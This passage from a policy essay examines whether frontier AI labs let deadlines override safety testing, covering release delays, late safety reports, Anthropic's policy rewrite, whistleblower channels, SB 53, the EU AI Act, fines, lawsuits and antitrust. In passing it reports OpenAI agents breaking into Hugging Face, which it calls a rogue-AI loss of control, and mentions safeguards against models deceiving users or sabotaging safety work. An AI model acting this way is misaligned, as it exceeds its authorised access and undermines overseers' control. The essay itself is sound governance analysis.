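The delay could still cost Anthropic a lot, because a model that starts training six weeks late will probably reach customers late. The company had also gone public that month, so new investors were watching. Amodei, its chief executive, claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. That is plausible, but such a general claim doesn't show how much this delay cost.

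The delay's effect on the field as a whole looks small. Lifland reported that the AI Futures Project expected it to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The forecasters used their quantitative model of AI progress and assumed that pretraining stopped for six weeks while other research and development continued. The effect is probably small because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the run starts late but gets more out of its computing power.

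Lifland thought the three-day estimate was slightly too low. The estimate also covers only how much later dangerous abilities would arrive. If Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a serious security flaw, the delay could be worth far more than pushing those abilities back three days. A delay can also be expensive for one company while barely slowing the field, if its rivals carry on.

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse. This is closer to a release gate and puts sales directly at risk, but the pause is too recent to show how long Anthropic will accept that risk.

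### Launches without a safety report

The record from 2025 is less flattering. In 2023, OpenAI and Google had promised the White House that they would publish reports on the safety tests for significant new models. xAI had made a looser promise of public transparency at an international summit in 2024. Several launches went ahead without such a report:

- OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that writes long research reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card on 25 February.
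- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and followed it with a short model card about three weeks later.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and did not publish a system card for it.
- xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card about six weeks later.

The companies defended launching models without safety reports. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need its own system card because it was not a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of ability. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, although it had not yet published the results. Critics replied that the public could already use these models, whatever the companies called them, and that a report published weeks later cannot help anyone decide whether a model is safe to use at launch.

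By April 2025, critics were accusing OpenAI of favouring speed over safety and failing to publish its safety reports on time, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). Twelve former employees had just told a court that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners.

A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or that anyone ignored a bad result, since the company may have finished testing and still been writing. But a report takes much less time and money than a good set of evaluations, and these companies did not delay the launch even for the report. Outsiders also could not tell whether the tests were unfinished or only the report was. These cases are fairly strong evidence that a promise to publish does not delay a launch unless the company makes publication a condition of release.

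### If a rival goes first

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced a clause that lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI has to make any such change public and stay more protective than the rival.

The argument for the clause is that strict protections on one model do little good once an equally dangerous model is available without them. An attacker would use the other model, while OpenAI's customers put up with the restrictions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks. The main danger is a race to the bottom, in which each company uses another's weaker protections to justify weakening its own.

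OpenAI's conditions limit that danger but don't remove it. If only two companies existed and both had this clause, neither could start a race, because each would have to keep its protections stronger than the other's. But if a third company had no such rule, and its protections were less than half as strong as theirs, the other two could both weaken their protections to just above its level.

The clause also gives a company under deadline pressure room to argue about whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable." The company has to judge this from the outside, with little information about how those safeguards work. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause so far, and did not cite it when it slowed Astra, so the clause is evidence only of what OpenAI might do under pressure.

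Shared rules would remove much of the reason for such a clause. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for safety standards that developers would share.

### Anthropic drops its unconditional promise

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause training a model if it could not put the required protections in place, whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also added a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

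Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Stronger models were available before longer studies produced results. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, which had been part of the policy's purpose.

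The second reason was that governments had turned towards competition and growth instead of helping to coordinate protections, as Anthropic had hoped they would by the time models became this capable. The third was that some of the protections for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report on defending a model against the most capable state hackers, in which RAND called the necessary security "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from the national security community.

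Anthropic could have kept its policy's old structure and defined the later levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them. It argued that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It was right about this, because a promise that a company can't keep is little use as a safeguard, and changing the policy openly is better than quietly redefining the levels.

The change is still a serious loss. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". That is more honest than waiting until a model had crossed one, but the company also withdrew the promise before keeping it could become very expensive. The third test depends on a rule written beforehand still existing when it is needed. Anthropic's pause rule, unlike the rule behind the Astra slowdown, did not last long enough to apply.

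Critics also dispute the claim that pausing alone achieves nothing. Anthropic argues that careful developers who stop will leave the field to careless ones. Amodei has more recently said that a pause is infeasible and undesirable. In response, Lifland favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, which he thinks would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating a slowdown. He would resume development, as slowly as possible, only if those negotiations failed. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether others would join a pause or take the lead. Nobody has tested this, and a six-week delay to one company's training run is too small to do so.

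### Scoring the cases

The Astra slowdown comes closest to passing all three tests. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 has a clearer link to test results but a weaker link to a written rule. The three cases at the bottom of the table are not delays, so their entries describe how each relates to the test.

| Case | Did it cost the company something? | Did test results cause it? | Did a prior rule require it? |
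|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, May 2025 | Some, though no known launch delay | Partly: the tests could not rule out the danger | Yes, though Anthropic applied it as a precaution |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Little: the model was free | No: OpenAI wanted time for more tests | Partly: the framework required testing, but not this delay |
| OpenAI's slowdown of Astra, August 2026 | Yes, but the amount is unknown | Partly: the Hugging Face break-in also mattered | Yes for stronger safeguards, no for the two-week training pause |
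| OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, probably a moderate amount | Yes, but alignment tests and not capability tests | Unclear: OpenAI had a standard, but its published thresholds cover capabilities |
| Anthropic's delay of its next training run, November 2026 | Probably, though no finished model was waiting | No known result | No |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases, November 2026 | Potentially a lot, but it is too early to tell | Unclear: the stated reason is weak misuse filters | Unclear |
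| Late or missing safety reports, 2025 | No: the launches went ahead | No sign that results played a part | Companies had promised reports but did not make launches wait for them |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | No: it could make future launches cheaper | No | It allows OpenAI to relax its rules |
| Anthropic's policy rewrite, February 2026 | No: it removed a potentially large cost | Partly: ambiguous results were one of the reasons | It removed a rule |

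## What happens when a developer breaks its own rules?

Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause, but a company under deadline pressure could also keep a rule on paper and break it quietly. In the earlier example, a company was due to launch a model on Tuesday with eight days of its biology uplift study left. Suppose its published framework requires it to finish the study first, but the chief executive launches anyway and the company describes the biology testing as complete in the system card. Only the evaluators, their managers and the people who approved the launch know otherwise. Nobody can punish the company until one of them talks or an outsider demands the records.

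### Reporting a breach from inside

At Anthropic, an evaluator who knew about such a breach could report it anonymously or by name. Anthropic promises a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the report is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. This matters because the RSO approves releases and may be one of the people who let the unfinished study pass. The company promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person who reported. Its reporting policy, updated in early 2026, also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

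However, the process is slow compared with a launch schedule. The board gets quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, and hears sooner only if the company has confirmed a report and found a material safety risk. If the evaluator reports the breach on the Friday before a Tuesday launch, the investigation could easily take longer than the eight days the study needed, and the policy doesn't require the company to pause the launch in the meantime. The quarterly updates are better at revealing patterns because they include unsubstantiated reports, so directors could notice if staff complained about shortened tests before every launch.

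Anthropic also promises to commission a third-party compliance review about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, not whether its decisions were right. Anthropic's policy doesn't require an uplift study or any other specific test before release, so in this example the reviewer might find every signature in place and no violation.

Anthropic first promised this review in October 2024, but as of late May 2026 its public log of policy updates listed no findings from any such review, and the policy doesn't require the company to publish them. Anthropic did publish its own list of lapses in 2024, which included the late tests and weak elicitation. The list shows that the company will admit to small failures, but Anthropic chose which ones to include.

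OpenAI's arrangements are less specific. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company detects safety incidents but doesn't describe an anonymous channel. Its Preparedness Framework directs staff who suspect a violation to a general company policy on raising concerns. OpenAI also assesses the governance framework at least once every 12 months and promises a remediation plan if it finds it hasn't followed the EU Code. But the company does this assessment itself, and the framework doesn't call for an outside reviewer.

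SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, adds some protection at both companies. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and bans retaliation against certain employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed this group. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator on the uplift study would probably qualify, but a product engineer who saw the launch emails or a contractor who ran the laboratory probably would not.

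### What the laws require

Three legal regimes could apply if the breach became public. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two state laws with one from Illinois and describes all three as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

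| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it require good testing? | No. A company must publish a framework, follow it and be honest about doing so | No. The duties are similar | Yes. The Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations, and the Code gives the details |
| Who enforces it? | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
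| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can a company rewrite its policy first? | Yes, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days | Probably, since the final law closely follows California's | It can rewrite its own framework, but not the Act's requirements |

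SB 53 makes a company's own promises legally binding but sets no minimum standard for them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). He had earlier called this a very low floor in Fortune (2026), since a company may change its plan whenever it needs to, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

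The developer in the example could therefore have avoided most of its legal trouble in California. It could have changed "before release" to "as soon as practicable" in its framework on Monday, then launched on Tuesday with a system card that admitted the study was unfinished. It would have had until the following month to publish its reasons for the change. It would have released the same model with the same evidence missing. The company is exposed under SB 53 because it left the rule in place and then made a false statement about it.

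The consequences also depend on which document contains the promise. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and covers SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes in May and said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A company that breaks a promise in its voluntary policy hasn't necessarily broken the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, although a misleading statement about either could still cause it trouble. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their most demanding promises out of the legally required framework.

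The EU's rules are harder to avoid this way. A signatory can edit its framework, but it must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, and it still has to carry out adequate evaluations. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of time for testing, and the Commission could use that as a benchmark when asking why a developer needed less. If the answer was poor, the Commission could fine the developer or order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

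### Would a fine be large enough?

In the Astra example, the developer loses $5 million for each day of delay, so waiting eight days for the study would cost it $40 million. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. Even if the developer were certain to be caught and fined the full amount, it would be $39 million better off launching on time.

The same company has annual revenue of $36.5 billion, so the EU could fine it up to about $1.1 billion. A 4% chance of the maximum fine would outweigh the $40 million. But regulators rarely impose the maximum for a first offence. If the likely fine were a tenth of that, the chance of being fined would have to be about 37%, which is high for a breach that only a few employees know about.

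This leaves out the cost of bad publicity, which could be much larger than a Californian fine, and the damage to the company if the model helped someone cause a disaster. It also assumes a single violation, while an attorney general could argue that a rushed launch involved several. Even 20 maximum fines would total only half the cost of the delay. SB 53 is more useful for making facts public than for making rushed launches unprofitable.

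### Complaints that OpenAI broke its framework

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Its February 2026 accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classified as "High" in cyber ability. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against such a model deceiving its users or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability was combined with long-range autonomy, but it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous", Fortune reported.

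OpenAI had used the safety report it published with the model to try to clarify the ambiguous rule. Its interpretation may well be what it had always meant. But a company that explains an unclear rule on launch day chooses an interpretation knowing which one would delay the launch. An evaluation plan avoids this problem by settling the rule's meaning beforehand.

The Midas Project made the second complaint in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's governance framework describes three risk tiers for each of several dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI hadn't published tiers for any major model since adopting the framework in May, or the required assessment of loss-of-control risk. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied, and pointed to its system cards and other published safety work.

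OpenAI could partly defend itself by pointing to its framework, in which it promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It may also have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. But SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, so the complaint that OpenAI didn't publish seems stronger than any claim that it didn't do the tests. Neither complaint shows that a deadline was the cause.

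The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies tend to break their promises when those promises conflict with shipping a model. The organization looks for violations, so its list can't show how often companies keep their promises even when doing so hurts them. The list does show that outsiders can check a specific promise with little effort. One person could read the framework and the system cards and see that the tiers were missing, but couldn't tell from those documents whether an uplift study had stopped eight days early.

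### What regulators have done since August

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. It relies on the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and apparently not on SB 53.

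Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in.

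One reason to use the older laws may be that SB 53 fits the break-in poorly. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a reportable incident when it causes death or injury, and the agents injured nobody. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. The older laws can also cost a company more. The unfair competition law limits penalties to $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation, so a false system card that misled a million customers could in theory cost $2.5 billion.

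The case also shows how hard it can be to investigate a developer. The attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the allegation is true, a regulator looking into an unfinished uplift study would face the same difficulty, because the company would hold the proof in its test logs and emails.

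The European Commission sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright on 1 September 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Mills describes the requests as the first enforcement actions under the new powers, but a request for information only starts a process that might end in a fine, and it doesn't imply that a company has done anything wrong.

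Private groups have also sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other organizations joined, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of unfair business practices. The groups use California's older unfair competition law because only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. Private plaintiffs under the older law must also show that they lost money or property, which a member of the public who was merely put at risk by a rushed launch would struggle to do.

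*Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One useful choice would be to ask developers for dated evaluation logs routinely, without waiting for a complaint.

### When caution helps a rival

Weak penalties matter more when a competitor is about to launch. Suppose two developers each have eight days of testing left. Waiting costs a developer $40 million in delayed sales. If only one waits, it also loses $100 million in sales to the other. A developer that launches without finishing its tests faces $70 million in expected losses from accidents, lawsuits and lost trust.

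If both developers wait, each loses $40 million. If both launch, each loses $70 million, so they would both prefer to wait together. But if only one launches, it gains $30 million and the other loses $140 million. Each is therefore $70 million better off launching, whatever the other does, so both launch. A fine would change their decision only if its expected cost were more than $70 million.

Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so the argument rests on a forecast, though a reasonable one.

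Caution can also benefit a company. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice after a few candidates told them this was why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but doubts that Anthropic's example is good enough, since Anthropic also pushes others to race by racing to stay ahead.

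The effect is probably stronger for safeguards that recruits can see, such as letting outside evaluators into the company's offices. A company gets little credit for spending eight more days on a biology study unless it publishes its testing dates.

### Can rivals agree to wait?

The two developers in the example could solve their problem by promising each other to wait, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise not to release a product for several weeks looks like an agreement to restrict supply. Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

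On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

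The subscribers face an obstacle because several executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed to anything, and antitrust law generally protects companies that ask the government for regulation, even regulation that would limit competition. A written pact on minimum testing periods would give plaintiffs much better evidence of an agreement.

An agreement between developers to go slowly might break antitrust law even if its motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that banned members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. In 1969 the Justice Department also brought an antitrust case against American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls.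 They settled without admitting it.

Unlike a ban on price competition, minimum testing periods would still let companies compete on price and quality. A court might well accept them if they were no longer than the testing required. It could also help if an independent body published the standard and each company decided for itself whether to adopt it, without discussing launch dates with its rivals. The EU Code already works somewhat like this, because each developer makes its commitments to the Commission and not to the other signatories.

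In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be a sensible first step for testing periods. Regulators could say which arrangements they would not challenge, although private plaintiffs could still sue.

### Proposals for mandatory testing

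A law that required every large developer to finish its tests would remove the need for an agreement, and no company covered by it would fall behind the others by obeying. In June 2026, Amodei proposed modelling such a law on aviation regulation. Frontier models would have to go through technical testing and auditing, and the authorities would block or reverse a release that didn't meet high safety standards. His November essay lists five principles for federal legislation: testing and auditing, risk assessments, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself (including the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days), and pacing the frontier.

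Mowshowitz quotes two further conditions from the essay. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from liability. The second condition matters for rushed testing because a developer would have little reason to investigate a danger that the required tests didn't cover if passing them gave it legal immunity.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for standards and funding for independent evaluators, and for a government power to "block or deter" the most dangerous deployments, but it also warns against overly broad regulatory power. Citing a TechCrunch report, Neely (2026) writes in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that Anthropic has drafted a bill along these lines. The reported draft would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed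 an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic hasn't published the full draft.

That power might not stop the launch in the example. The government would have little evidence that the model posed an imminent risk, because the developer hadn't finished the uplift study. A law aimed at rushed testing would need to put the burden of proof on the developer, or let a judge block a release simply because a required test was incomplete.

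OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would give evaluators less power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator can't block a deployment. OpenAI would also write state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act into federal law, which the institute describes as "reverse federalism". Companies nationwide would then have to publish and follow a framework, but they could presumably still choose an undemanding one.

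Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill in September. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If the penalty ran only until the developer finished its study, launching eight days early would cost it at most $2 million per violation, still far less than the $40 million it would gain.

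Congress may take up these ideas when Democrats gain control of both houses in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the ideas to have a better chance in that Congress but notes that the White House may be hostile. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's plan outside Anthropic.

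### Do these rules favour the largest companies?

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that a large company asks for rules that it can afford to follow and its smaller competitors can't. Neely makes a narrower argument, that a regulated company tends to set standards it can meet.

The cost of testing partly supports the charge. A full evaluation that costs $10 million would take about 0.03% of annual revenue at a company earning $36.5 billion, but 1.7% at one earning $600 million. The larger company can also book scarce evaluators more easily. Lawmakers have tried to protect smaller developers by applying the main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute that this spares them the burden. A fast-growing startup has to build a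 compliance team before it reaches the threshold, and its business customers may demand the same tests anyway.

On the other hand, a mandatory testing period costs the largest companies the most in delayed sales, and exempt rivals could launch sooner. The revenue threshold also creates a safety problem, because a small company can train a dangerous model. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by basing the duty to test on a model's abilities and the fee on the company's revenue. Similarly, the FDA waives its review fee for a small company's first drug application but still requires the same evidence that the drug is safe.
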